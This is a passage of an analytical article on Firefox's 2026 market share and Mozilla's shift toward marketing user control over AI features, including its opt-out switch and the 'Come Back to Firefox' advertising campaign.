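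Cloudflare's figures are steadier. Firefox's share stayed between 3.64% and 3.79% every month from January to September, apart from the jump in May, which TechnologyChecker could not explain. Its third-quarter share was 0.2 percentage points lower than a year earlier. On desktop it fell from 8.04% to 7.40%, while on phones it rose slightly.

That is a real decline on desktop, where most of the protesters presumably use Firefox, but it isn't evidence that AI was the cause. Firefox's share had already been falling for years, and Microsoft's Edge, which also has plenty of AI features, gained more than a percentage point of desktop traffic over the same period.

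Two million people may have turned on the switch. If Firefox had lost that many users, its share of Cloudflare's traffic would have fallen by only about 0.04 percentage points, less than it fell between March and April. Cloudflare identifies browsers mainly by the description they send to websites, so it would still count people who moved to a fork as Firefox users if the fork identifies itself as Firefox.

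### Selling control

By the summer, Mozilla's executives were describing Firefox differently. In December, Enzor-DeMeo had wanted it to become a "modern AI browser". In June, Varma called Firefox "not an AI company" in a podcast interview, according to The AI Report's *Ajit Varma, Firefox* (2026). Its summary also says he called every AI feature opt-in, a term the Firefox for Web Developers account had said in February that it mostly avoided.

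Varma argued for control at more length in August, in TechRadar's *Striking the right balance starts with recognising that every user has different*. He said "only a small minority" of users disabled AI features, but that people regularly told Mozilla they valued knowing the controls were there. His "small minority" probably comes from the same data as Enzor-DeMeo's percentages, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

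The switch can be valuable even to people who never use it. Some may be more willing to try an assistant if they know they can get rid of it, and others who trust Mozilla today may want protection in case they lose that trust. Varma gave no figures for how many people felt this way.

He also presented the controls as preparation for more AI. He said Mozilla had released them before Smart Window, and he expected Firefox to offer a personal agent that helps with tasks, voice navigation, and small apps and extensions that people create with AI. Mozilla still intended to build an AI browser, and since December it had mostly changed how it described its plans, now talking first about the user's right to refuse such a browser.

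Mozilla followed that order in its blog post of 2 September, describing first the switch that blocks everything, then the settings for individual features, and only then promoting Smart Window, its "most integrated AI experience".

On 25 October, Mozilla took this message to a wider public with an advertising campaign called "Come Back to Firefox". Its film, about what happened to the internet, reunites stars of early internet videos. According to Tech Times UK, Overly Attached Girlfriend represents companies gathering personal information, Dancing Matt represents tracking, and Annoying Orange, a talking piece of fruit, represents unwanted AI. The narrator calls an AI feature that repeatedly prompts for attention "annoying".

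The film ends by promising that AI features in Firefox are always optional, according to Lucky (2026) in *死去的迷因集體復活！Firefox攜手YouTuber元老們拍廣告 重返沒有演算法追蹤的黃金年代*, an article for the Taiwanese site 4Gamers. Enzor-DeMeo introduced the campaign on LinkedIn by complaining that the internet now follows people, interrupts them and asks for permissions it has already taken, as quoted in *Firefox tente de faire revivre le « bon vieux temps » d'Internet*.

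The 1% and 3% figures leave out former users, whom Mozilla was trying to win back. Mozilla had also just introduced a redesign that BDM's *Nous devons donner aux internautes une raison de redécouvrir Firefox* (2026) calls the browser's most ambitious since 2021. The title is Varma's remark that Mozilla must give people a reason to rediscover Firefox.

Control over AI is a sensible thing to advertise to that audience. The Pew survey suggests that many people are wary of AI, and a switch is easy to explain in a short film. The switch can attract new users even if few existing users turn it on.

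But people can also apply the advertisement's complaint to Firefox itself. A former user who returns because of the advertisement will still see offers of AI, including the tab-suggestion button that comes back after they choose "cancel", until they find the setting that blocks these offers.
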